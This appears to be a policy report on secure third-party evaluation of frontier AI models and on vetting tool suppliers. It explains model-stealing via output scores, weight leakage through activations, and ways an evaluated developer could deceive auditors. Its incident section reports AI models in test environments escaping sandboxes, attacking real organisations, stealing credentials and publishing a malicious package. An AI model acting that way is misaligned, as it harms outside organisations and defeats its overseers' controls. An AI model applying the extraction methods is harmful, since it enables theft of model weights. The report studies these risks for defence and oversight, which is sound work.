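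Internal chat is harder to share safely, because an attacker who hijacked an evaluator's account with access to all of Slack could search years of secrets from every team, along with staff's private remarks. The Cathedral Systems break-in at Anthropic suggests the concern is realistic. Without chat, though, evaluators may see the final safety document and miss the warnings an engineer posted while colleagues were writing it. A developer could give evaluators read-only access, on company-owned devices, to the channels about the training run or incident under review, and log every search. The evaluators should also see a list of the channels they can't open, so they know what to ask for.

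OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who work on its premises. A developer needs this power to exclude a spy or someone about to join a competitor, but could also use it to exclude a known critic. Transluce's terms provide for screening on security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Requiring written reasons for each rejection would make abuse easier to spot.

Redactions hide information from the public after the evaluator has seen it. They can keep a report from revealing a training method or a way to get past a monitor, but they can also remove the evidence behind an embarrassing conclusion, so that readers can't judge whether it is sound. The summer pilot had the weakest terms on this point. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, but METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from their public summary. Apollo, Transluce and METR at Anthropic all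 won the right to explain publicly how redactions affect their work, which they can do without revealing the developers' secrets.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is broader. It keeps rivals from learning what OpenAI is developing, but it also covers the models that nobody outside the company can otherwise examine. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above management will read them, but the public will not. A delay would protect most of the commercial secret while withholding less from the public. For instance, Transluce could publish its results when OpenAI releases the model or after six months, whichever comes first.

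A cooling-off period can also address the fear of leaks to rivals by barring evaluators from working for a competitor or assessing its models for some time after they leave. It doesn't restrict what they can see during the evaluation. The period should last about as long as the secrets remain useful, which for some research ideas is only a few weeks.

Long cooling-off periods would be hard on small evaluation organisations. If a six-month bar follows each four-month assignment, a specialist can work inside a developer for only four months in every ten, so keeping six people there would take 15 specialists. They could spend the gap testing public models or return to the same developer. Somebody still has to pay them, and if the developer does, the organisation becomes more dependent on the company it evaluates.

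## Letting evaluators study a model without copying it

These agreements rely on evaluators to keep the developer's secrets, and on the developer not to study the evaluators' tests. Engineers can reduce the need for this trust by letting evaluators analyse a model on machines that prevent them from copying it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), academics now largely agree that such systems allow deeper outside scrutiny, but practice still falls short of what is possible.

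### What each arrangement can run

The table starts with the arrangement that sends the most out of the developer's building.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What the developer sees of the tests | Largest model in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Results of permitted analyses | Everything | About 744 billion parameters |
| Supervised room | Whatever the developer's machine displays | Nearly everything | Any model the developer can run |
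| Protected hardware | Results that both sides agreed to release | Only what the evaluator chooses to show | About 744 billion parameters |
| Secure multi-party computation | The final result | Nothing | 7 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An answer and a proof that it is genuine | The prompts | 13 billion parameters |

With a research interface, the developer runs the model and publishes a list of permitted commands. An evaluator might send a short program that runs 500 prompts and returns the average activation at layer 60. The developer's server checks that the program uses only permitted commands, runs it and sends back the result. This is the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues described. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) lists several kinds of test that need more than a model's outputs, including fine-tuning and gradient analysis,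 which measures how strongly each part of an input affects the answer. But the developer can read every prompt the evaluator sends and could train its next model to pass the test.

Evaluators can work in a supervised room on the developer's premises, using a machine with no outside connection. Apollo Research has mentioned secure rooms like those governments use for classified work as a way to prevent theft. In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* called on-site work the preferred format but said it was not yet feasible. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to on-site work.

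Working at a developer's offices does not guarantee evaluators access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in but could not query the main model involved.

### Tests inside protected hardware

Protected hardware can hide the developer's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's prompts from the developer. Both encrypt their data before sending it to an enclave, and both use remote attestation to check the program that will handle it.

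*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early trial in 2024 by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They tested GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of data, as stand-ins for a secret model and secret test data. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing and approving the code.

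On 27 August 2026 Google announced a test with real secrets, in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller closed models. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

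1. One side rents a server and starts the agreed software. It can switch the server off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks the server for a signed report and checks which software is running.
3. Each side uploads its code and its secrets. It can black out parts of the code if a tool confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
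4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
5. The server runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides chose, and closes down.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

The second half of that claim requires some trust in Google. Trask and colleagues found it too hard to rebuild the model's software from open functions alone, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and the server was in Google's cloud. The design assumes that the cloud company will not collude with the chipmaker against a user, but here the cloud company also owned the model. An evaluator that wants protection from Google would be safer using another company's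 cloud and verifying the attestation report itself.

The pilot hid the questions but gave AVERI only black-box access, meaning that it could send prompts and judge the answers. The pilot also ran on a single H100 chip, whose 80 gigabytes of memory can hold about 40 billion weights at two bytes each. Even so, it came sooner than it might have. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure evaluations of this kind were one to four years away.

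### Doing it with mathematics alone

Cryptographic methods remove the need to trust a chipmaker. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) considers both cryptography and hardware as ways to protect the developer's and the evaluator's secrets.

Secure multi-party computation lets two sides calculate something together without showing each other their inputs. Suppose the developer's model has a single weight, 7, and the evaluator's input is 3. A helper picks two random numbers, 5 and 2, and their product, 10. It splits each of the three into random pieces and gives each side one piece of each, so that neither side knows the numbers. The two sides then reveal only the differences 7 − 5 = 2 and 3 − 2 = 1, which tell them nothing about 7 or 3. With their pieces they can compute the product of the weight and the input:

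10 + (2 × 2) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 1) = 21

In a real model, the sides keep each intermediate result in pieces and combine only the pieces of the final answer. Otherwise, the evaluator could divide 21 by 3 and learn the weight.

The masking and messaging take time. *Auditor in a box*, a proposal for automated auditing, warns that the computation and communication required can be prohibitive. PUMA, a multi-party system published in 2023, needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take nearly a year. Newer systems may be faster, but the best closed models are also far larger than the one PUMA ran.

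A zero-knowledge proof lets an evaluator check that an answer came from a particular set of weights without seeing them. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds the developer to those weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer then produces a proof that the committed weights yield that answer from the given prompt. The developer still sees the prompt. In 2024 a system called zkLLM produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is too slow for a large evaluation but could be practical for checking a few dozen answers.

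### The glass-box proposal

None of the tests above gave an outsider a protected view inside a closed frontier model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a design meant to provide one. The design, called "de facto glass-box", has three parts.

The first part is protected hardware, which holds the weights and the evaluator's tests, as in the Google pilot. The second is an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, a standard set of commands for studying the model. An evaluator could then write a test once and run it on several developers' models, and each developer could review the same commands in advance. The third part is a governed exit, which limits what results can leave so that an evaluator cannot extract the model piece by piece.

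A test for deception might begin with both sides checking the attestation report and sending in their secrets. The evaluator then asks the interface to run 3,000 conversations, average the activations at one layer over each reply, and apply a detector to the averages. The interface runs those commands but would refuse a request to print a block of weights. The detector produces 3,000 scores. The exit program checks that the file of scores has the agreed format and size, deducts its size from the evaluator's total allowance, and releases it.

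The proposal includes a formal threat model (a precise statement of who might attack the system and what they can do), an analysis of the remaining risks, and three ways to deploy the system, each of which spreads trust differently. The server's location matters a great deal because the known attacks on protected hardware work best for someone who can open the machine. A developer hosting the server could try to read the tests or forge a report, while an evaluator hosting it could try to extract the weights. A neutral data centre protects each side from the other, but both then depend on its staff.

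According to the proposal, the hardware is production-ready, while the instrumentation is a concrete design that still has to be built and tested. Calling the hardware production-ready is fair for speed and availability, but it overstates security. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still gives significant protection as one layer among several.

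Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested a similar design on a platform sold by Tinfoil. The available account is Tinfoil's own post, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). The test ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight protected H200 chips. The model was presumably compressed, because at two bytes per weight it would not fit in the chips' combined memory of about 1.1 terabytes. Researchers studied its internals with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out activations as each layer runs.

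McCann-Sayles and Verma report that protection causes a slowdown of 33 to 38%, mostly because the tool stops the chip from replaying a recorded sequence of operations, so the processor has to send each instruction separately over an encrypted link. But their baseline is an unprotected test that also sends each instruction separately. In the same post, ordinary unprotected operation took 0.445 seconds and the protected test took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long, though these timings seem to come from another model. An evaluator can probably accept a one-day test taking five days, but the developer has to set aside the chips for longer.

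The test shows that the tool and the hardware can work together on a large model. It put no secrets at risk, so an evaluator would want to see someone try to break the exit program before relying on it. If the developer's staff could veto individual results, they could hide embarrassing ones, just as they could with redactions. A rule that both sides approve before the test, and that checks only the format and size of results, gives them less opportunity to do this.

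### What activations and scores give away

An evaluator who can read activations might seem to need no exit program, since activations are not weights. The first difficulty is their volume. In a model with 80 layers, where each layer produces 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, one token generates:

80 × 10,000 × 2 = 1,600,000 bytes, or 1.6 megabytes

A million tokens, roughly the length of ten novels, would produce 1.6 terabytes of raw activations. An evaluator allowed to export that much could hide the 610-gigabyte version of Mistral Large 4 in it. Under the limit of 320 megabytes a day worked out earlier for protecting weights, the evaluator could export the raw activations of only 200 tokens a day.

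Activations can also help someone work out the weights. The simplest kind of layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W to give its output y, so y = Wx. If the input and output each have two numbers, two different examples are usually enough to solve for all four weights. If they each have 10,000 numbers, 10,000 suitable examples determine all 100 million weights, apart from rounding errors. Each token gives one example, and 10,000 tokens is only about 7,500 words of text.

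Real layers are harder to reconstruct because they combine several tables with steps that are not simple multiplication. Someone who sees only the numbers passing between layers might get only an approximation. But even a brief look at the raw files shows how many layers the model has and how wide they are, which many developers keep secret.

Output scores leak information about a model in a similar way. Before a model picks a token, its final layer gives every token in its vocabulary a score. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that customers who could only send prompts and read the results could use these scores to recover the final layer of commercial models.

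For example, suppose a tiny model's final layer receives two hidden numbers, *p* and *q*, and gives three tokens the scores *p*, *q* and *p* + *q*. A customer who collects the score lists (2, 3, 5), (1, 4, 5) and (6, 1, 7) will notice that the third score is always the sum of the other two. The three scores therefore depend on only two hidden numbers, which reveals that the model's width is two. The pattern also shows how the layer combines those numbers, up to a choice of units. In a model with a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same kind of pattern appears after about 10,000 complete score lists.

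Companies usually showed customers only the few highest scores. But some also offered a setting called logit bias, which raises or lowers the score of any chosen token. A customer could use it to raise each token in turn into the top few, and so assemble the full list of scores.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* suggests removing the setting, or replacing it with a list of tokens the model must not use. A developer could also add random numbers before the final step, so that the model looks wider than it is. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. More recently, *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores slightly to hide the width.

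Evaluators have good uses for exact scores, so a developer may not want to distort them. It could instead cap the number of full score lists it provides. In the example above, an evaluator with 5,000 lists could learn only that the width is at least 5,000. The cap would have to apply to the combined total for all of an evaluator's accounts and those of any other evaluator who might share results with them.

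### What summaries lose

If an evaluator exports one two-byte score per token, a million tokens produce two megabytes instead of 1.6 terabytes. Exporting one yes-or-no answer for each of 1,000 conversations produces 125 bytes. Neither file is large enough to hold a useful share of the weights.

A few bits of output can be enough to reveal a secret. Fourteen yes-or-no questions, starting with whether a model's width is above 8,192, are enough to identify any width up to 16,384. An evaluator could extract a 256-bit encryption key with 256 such questions if the program answering them can read the key. Limits on output volume therefore work only if someone also reviews each question. *Auditor in a box* has both sides sign a plan that fixes the inputs, steps and permitted outputs, and it can restrict each run to a single bit of output.

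The same proposal puts an open-weight language model inside the enclave to read private records. An evaluator could ask it how many of 300,000 internal transcripts show an attempt to evade monitoring, and receive only the number. The working demonstration is not yet secure, because anyone can sign in as either side. The language model might also make mistakes, or the developer could plant text in the records to mislead it. Because this model's weights are public, the developer could test planted text on its own copy until it found some that worked.

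A more basic problem is that an evaluator has to decide what to summarise before seeing the result. A deception score measures how often a known pattern appears, so it can't reveal a habit that nobody thought to measure. Averaging over a whole reply can also hide a signal that lasts for only three tokens.

Evaluators can avoid much of this loss by exploring the raw activations on the developer's machines and exporting only their conclusions. They can examine one strange token, trace it back through the layers and revise their question as they go. They will remember some of what they see, but they cannot memorise 1.6 terabytes of data. Working this way requires a supervised room or an interactive session inside the enclave.

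### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much deeper access to a model helps an audit. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audits, and varied the probes' size, access to the model and number of queries. For lie detection, they scored each probe by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

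For lies, they used four open language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The models answered true-or-false questions, sometimes after an instruction to deceive. The average scores were:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text and output scores only | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer with 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts without that access. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although results for one of the four models, Mistral's, kept improving.

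The probes also needed very little data from inside the model. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over a reply and condensed them to 256 numbers per reply. At two bytes per number, 3,000 replies take up about 1.5 megabytes, slightly less than the raw activations of one token in the 80-layer example. So for a known kind of lie, a developer could let evaluators export nearly all the useful data with little risk to the weights.

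The probes were much worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, where the model picks a different answer because the user has stated a harmful intent, they did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, probably because they overfitted to one kind. A summary designed around a known problem could fail in the same way on a new one.

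The other two audits used much smaller models, with only five inputs. One estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Extra queries and a larger probe helped most. Access to the internals helped little, as one would expect, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs.

The third task was to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response or its response to a different input. Probes that saw only the prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Adding the raw score and the hidden layers raised the average to about 0.69. No amount of black-box testing could replace that access, because the developer had chosen a false response that looked plausible.

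Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another. For example, an auditor denied access to a model's internals might ask for more queries instead. This is useful in negotiations, but a developer could misuse it by offering queries when only access to the internals would help. The study also left out fine-tuning, training data and skilled people who adapt as they work. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

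### Is this the model that customers use?

A careful evaluation is of little use if the developer supplies one model for testing and runs another. This can happen without any cheating, for example if the developer compresses the model after the test, trains it further, or sends some requests to a cheaper version. The attestation in the Google pilot covered the software in the enclave, but Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights were the ones Google serves to customers.

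The most direct check compares hashes, or fingerprints, of the weights. Before the test, the developer gives the evaluator the hash of the weights file. The approved program in the enclave calculates the hash of the weights it loads and includes it in the signed results. The machines that serve customers do the same each time they start. If all three hashes match, the weights are identical.

This works only if the serving machines also use protected hardware, since the owner of an ordinary server can make it report any hash. It also fails if the developer serves a four-bit version, which has a different hash. An approved program could compress the model inside an enclave and sign a record linking the old hash to the new one. That would show where the smaller version came from, but not that it behaves the same way, so the evaluator should repeat the most important tests on it.

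Without protected servers, an evaluator can send prompts through ordinary customer accounts, run the same prompts on the copy it tested, and compare the answers. If the developer reveals the seed for each answer, the method that Rinberg and colleagues used to look for hidden data can show whether the tested weights would have produced nearly the same tokens. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a version for models that the public cannot use, in which an auditor with a staff member's account looks for changes in the answers over time.

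Suppose a developer sends 1% of requests to a different model, and the comparison always recognises it. The chance that 300 random checks include at least one such request is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The developer must not be able to tell which accounts belong to the evaluator, or it could send all requests from those accounts to the tested model. It could also apply different filters or hidden instructions to different customers. These affect the model's answers without changing its weights, so an evaluator needs to check them separately.

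A matching fingerprint or a zero-knowledge proof shows that a particular model ran in a particular place, but doesn't rule out that the developer is running a more dangerous one on another cluster. *Auditor in a box* makes this distinction and suggests that a human evaluator with wide access should return periodically to look for systems that the automated checks don't cover. But according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations so far have not let evaluators into a developer's live internal systems, where they would have to look for an undeclared model.

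## Vetting tool suppliers and their owners

An evaluator needs software to search a developer's live systems for an undeclared model, and that software can read whatever it searches. Many of the developer's own tools also come from outside suppliers, and they keep their access if the supplier is bought, hacked or served with a government order. Supplier capture means that a foreign state or a rival gains control of a tool or its maker in one of these ways, or through pressure or recruitment. A developer may vet its own staff thoroughly yet know very little about the people who can change the software those staff use.

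### Tools that reach weights or telemetry

| Tool | What it can reach | What a captured version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | The machines, disks and network that hold the weights | Copy weights from unprotected memory, or cut the developer off |
| Experiment tracker, which records training runs | Settings, results and sometimes checkpoints | Show a rival which ideas worked |
| Web analytics | Customers' account details and behaviour | Give phishers a list of targets |
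| Coding assistant | Source code, and any password in the files it opens | Copy the code or insert a flaw |
| Package registry and the libraries it delivers | Every machine that installs them | Run hostile code inside the network |
| Evaluation environment | Unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and their transcripts | Leak the transcripts, or let a model attack outsiders |
| Auditor's monitoring software | Logs, and activations if the audit covers them | Copy what it monitors, or hide misconduct from the auditor |

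The list should include free software, even though the developer has no contract with its maintainers. It should also include the auditor's software, but a developer could use the risk as an excuse to reject every tool an auditor brings. It would be fairer for the developer to ask for the source code, build the program from it, and send its results out through a channel both sides can inspect.

A developer can also use fewer suppliers. If 30 suppliers each have a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one breach is 45%. With 10 suppliers, it is 18%.

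### How someone takes over a tool

The simplest way to gain influence over a supplier is to buy it. In 1970, the US and West German intelligence services secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades they read the messages of governments that used its rigged products. The public learned the full story only in 2020. An investor with a small stake can also gain influence through a seat on the board or a loan that the company can't easily repay.

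A state can also use its laws to compel a supplier to help it. Under Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, all organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". Lawyers disagree about how far this applies outside China. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control when served with a valid order, even if they store it abroad. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets the government order a company to maintain the technical ability to provide data, and generally forbids the company from revealing the order.

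These laws differ in how much independent courts supervise their use and how easily a company can fight an order, which affects how likely abuse is. But a supplier in any of the three countries might receive an order that it can neither refuse nor disclose, so a developer should ask every supplier the same questions about who can compel it. The developer has less to worry about if the supplier can't read any of the data it holds.

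A supplier's engineer may be easier to recruit as a spy than one of the developer's own, whom the developer probably watches more closely. A spy can also join an open-source project as a volunteer. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems, then put a backdoor in two releases in early 2024. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was or whether a state was involved.

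Attackers can also break into the supplier and insert malicious code into an update, which customers then install. In 2020 about 18,000 customers of SolarWinds, a US company, received a backdoor in routine updates to its network-monitoring software. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

### What the public record shows

No publicly documented case shows a foreign state capturing a frontier developer's tool and using it to reach weights or internal telemetry. The threat is plausible because states have captured other organisations' tools, as in the Crypto AG and SolarWinds cases. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because Crypto AG's owners kept their ownership secret for half a century.

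The documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 involve criminals, curious users and mistakes.

| Incident | What it exposed | What no public evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Contact and account details of some OpenAI users | Loss of prompts, passwords or keys |
| LiteLLM, March and October 2026 | Credentials on machines that ran poisoned releases | Theft of a frontier developer's weights |
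| Mercor, March 2026 | Possibly sensitive company and user data | How much of its AI customers' project data leaked |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Unauthorised use of a restricted model | Copying of the weights |
| Irregular, disclosed July and August 2026 | Outside organisations' credentials and data | Loss of the developers' weights or customer data |

Mixpanel supplied analytics for the website where programmers manage their OpenAI accounts. Hackers broke into Mixpanel with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), and exported names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account identifiers. Mixpanel discovered the attack on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). OpenAI dropped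 Mixpanel and raised its requirements for other suppliers. The stolen data could help someone write convincing phishing emails to programmers. Analytics companies can usually count visits without knowing names, so an AI developer could send them random codes instead.

### From a poisoned library to Claude Mythos

LiteLLM is a free library that programs use to send prompts to many companies' models. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two poisoned versions to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, where they stayed for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Hidden code searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran as part of their release process.

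The security firm Snyk says that programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. At two million a day, they would download it about 56,000 times in 40 minutes, though many of those downloads would be of older, safe versions.

One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, but neither that figure nor the reported loss of customers' project data had been confirmed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*).

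In April a few members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered to only about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, leaked in the Mercor breach, and guessed where the model was. Members used the model, but no one has reported that they copied its weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the supplier's environment, according to The Next Web. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must already have got in too, but he offered no evidence.

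If Bloomberg's account is right, a flaw in the security of the Trivy scanner helped outsiders find a restricted model at a company three steps along the supply chain. Anthropic could have listed Mercor as a supplier without knowing that Mercor used LiteLLM, or that LiteLLM used Trivy.

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. LiteLLM (2026) reported that on 21 October the new process built, signed and published a malicious version. A valid signature shows that a release came from the supplier's system, so it offers little protection once an attacker controls that system. LiteLLM's incident reports also describe a fault, found in March, that could write API keys into usage logs and monitoring traces. Anyone allowed to read those records could have seen the keys.

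### One fault at Irregular, three developers

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking abilities for several developers. It gives a model a fictional target to break into on a network that should have no internet connection. In 2026 some of its test environments were connected to the internet, and models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI used the connection to break into real organisations, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

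Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models attacked real systems. In one test, Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real website's. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, which ran on 15 real systems before it was removed about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model stole and used the company's credentials. In the third incident, an unreleased Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it recognised that the target was real.

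OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website under similar conditions and used credentials it found to operate the site. Meta blamed Irregular for allowing internet access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic said the test machines had no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. The fault therefore harmed outsiders far more than it threatened the developers' own secrets.

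Anthropic's incidents began in April, but it found them only on 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to search 141,006 test runs. Only six of those runs were involved, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's own case on 29 July. The UK's AI Security Institute noticed unauthorised actions in one of its own tests within three days, because its monitoring detected unusual data transfers.

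Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the matching name, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, and promised better records and monitoring. It also argued that some tests need controlled internet access, since real attackers have it. That is fair, but such a test needs someone or something ready to stop it immediately.

### When a rival buys the supplier

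A domestic competitor can also capture a supplier. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Cursor makes a coding assistant that lets customers choose between models. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

A coding assistant handles both programmers' questions and the models' answers. A rival that owned one could use those answers to train an imitation, or study code that customers would never have sent it directly. OpenAI therefore had a plausible security reason to act, but withdrawing its models also makes a competitor's product less attractive. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason mattered. Cursor's customers, who had done nothing to cause the change, had 76 days to adjust.

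### Vetting a supplier step by step

Suppose a developer wants to use an outside company's experiment tracker for its training runs. The developer first checks what the tracker can read, change and send out, which of the supplier's staff can log in, and which other companies' tools the supplier relies on. It may find that the tracker stores checkpoints by default, although the researchers only want charts. The developer can then keep the weights out of the supplier's reach by turning off that setting, before investigating who owns the supplier.

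The developer then traces ownership. Suppose a state investment fund owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the tracker's maker. The fund can choose the maker's directors, because it controls the holding company and the holding company controls the maker. Multiplying the stakes gives 36%, which hides that control by making the fund look like a minority owner. The developer should follow the votes up the chain and also ask about lenders, veto rights, large customers, and the location of engineers who can change the product. It has to repeat these checks after each sale or funding round.

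Next it inspects the code and pins it, meaning its machines install only the exact version it has checked. The pin has to cover every library the tracker uses. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image in March were safe because that image used pinned versions. In October the attackers poisoned the image as well, so it would not have protected anyone who took the newest release.

Waiting before installing an update gives others time to find a problem.

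| Poisoned release | Time before discovery | Would a seven-day wait have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Less than a day | Yes |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About five weeks | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About nine months | No |

Waiting a week before installing updates helps against thieves who are noticed quickly, but not against patient ones, who are more likely to be states. It also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, so the developer needs a faster route for urgent fixes.

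If possible, the developer should run the tracker on its own machines, so that the supplier holds no data to lose, sell or hand over. The developer then has to maintain the software itself. In July, OpenAI's models escaped through a package service that was, according to ComplexDiscovery, a bought-in product called Artifactory. Running it internally did not remove its flaw. The tracker also shouldn't be able to contact outside addresses. Blocking outbound traffic would have stopped the malware in LiteLLM in March from sending credentials to a lookalike address. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default.

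Evaluation suppliers need extra checks. Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to let the model try to escape under supervision. They also have to monitor each run in real time, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that may turn out to be false.

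### What the contract should require

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, updated in June 2026, show what a large developer can demand. They apply to companies that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf. Suppliers must name everyone with access, get approval for subcontractors and report security incidents within 24 hours of learning of them. OpenAI can inspect their records and premises during the contract and for a year afterwards. Suppliers must also report government requests for confidential data, unless the law forbids it, and challenge requests that are unlawful or overbroad.

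The terms contain no express clause on changes of ownership, although OpenAI's main contracts might. Suppliers must warn OpenAI if they become a "Covered Person", a US legal category that includes companies majority-owned by certain foreign states. These terms would not require a warning if a US rival of OpenAI bought the supplier.

A change-of-control clause for the tracker could require the supplier to give notice of a sale as early as the law allows, and before the buyer gets any access. It should let the developer suspend the tool the same day, retrieve its data and have the supplier delete whatever remains. Large minority stakes and new board seats should also trigger the clause.

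A commentary in SC Media proposes contract clauses that would have helped in the Irregular case. The supplier would keep a dated record of the settings used in each test, warn every customer whose tests passed through a faulty system, and check past tests when it later finds a fault. The duty to warn customers could conflict with OpenAI's terms, which forbid suppliers to tell third parties about incidents involving OpenAI's systems or confidential data unless OpenAI directs it or the law requires it. This restriction prevents confused announcements but could delay a warning to another developer. The contract should let a supplier describe a shared fault to affected customers without naming other customers.

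OpenAI also requires a supplier's assigned staff to get its approval before doing similar work for another AI laboratory at the same time. This can make scarce specialists less available, much as a cooling-off period does with evaluators.

Finally, the developer has to know how it would manage without the tracker. It can keep copies of its records in a format that other programs can read, and switch the tracker off for a day to see what breaks. A replacement that takes six months to install is too slow if the developer gets 76 days' notice. OpenAI could drop Mixpanel quickly because OpenAI's service didn't depend on web analytics. Few developers could leave their cloud provider that fast, so encryption and control of the keys matter more with cloud providers.

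### The rules for US defence contractors

The US government already has rules on foreign ownership, control or influence for any company that needs clearance for classified work. The company must disclose foreign holders of 5% or more of its shares, foreign directors, foreign debts and important sources of foreign income. It must also tell the government when it begins negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer.

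Foreign ownership doesn't automatically disqualify the company. The government chooses an arrangement according to how much power the owner has.

| Foreign owner's position | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|
| A minority stake with no right to a board seat | The board formally bars the owner from classified material |
| A board seat without control | Cleared US directors join the board and oversee security |
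| Control of the company | The owner keeps a limited voice, and the most sensitive secrets may need extra approval |
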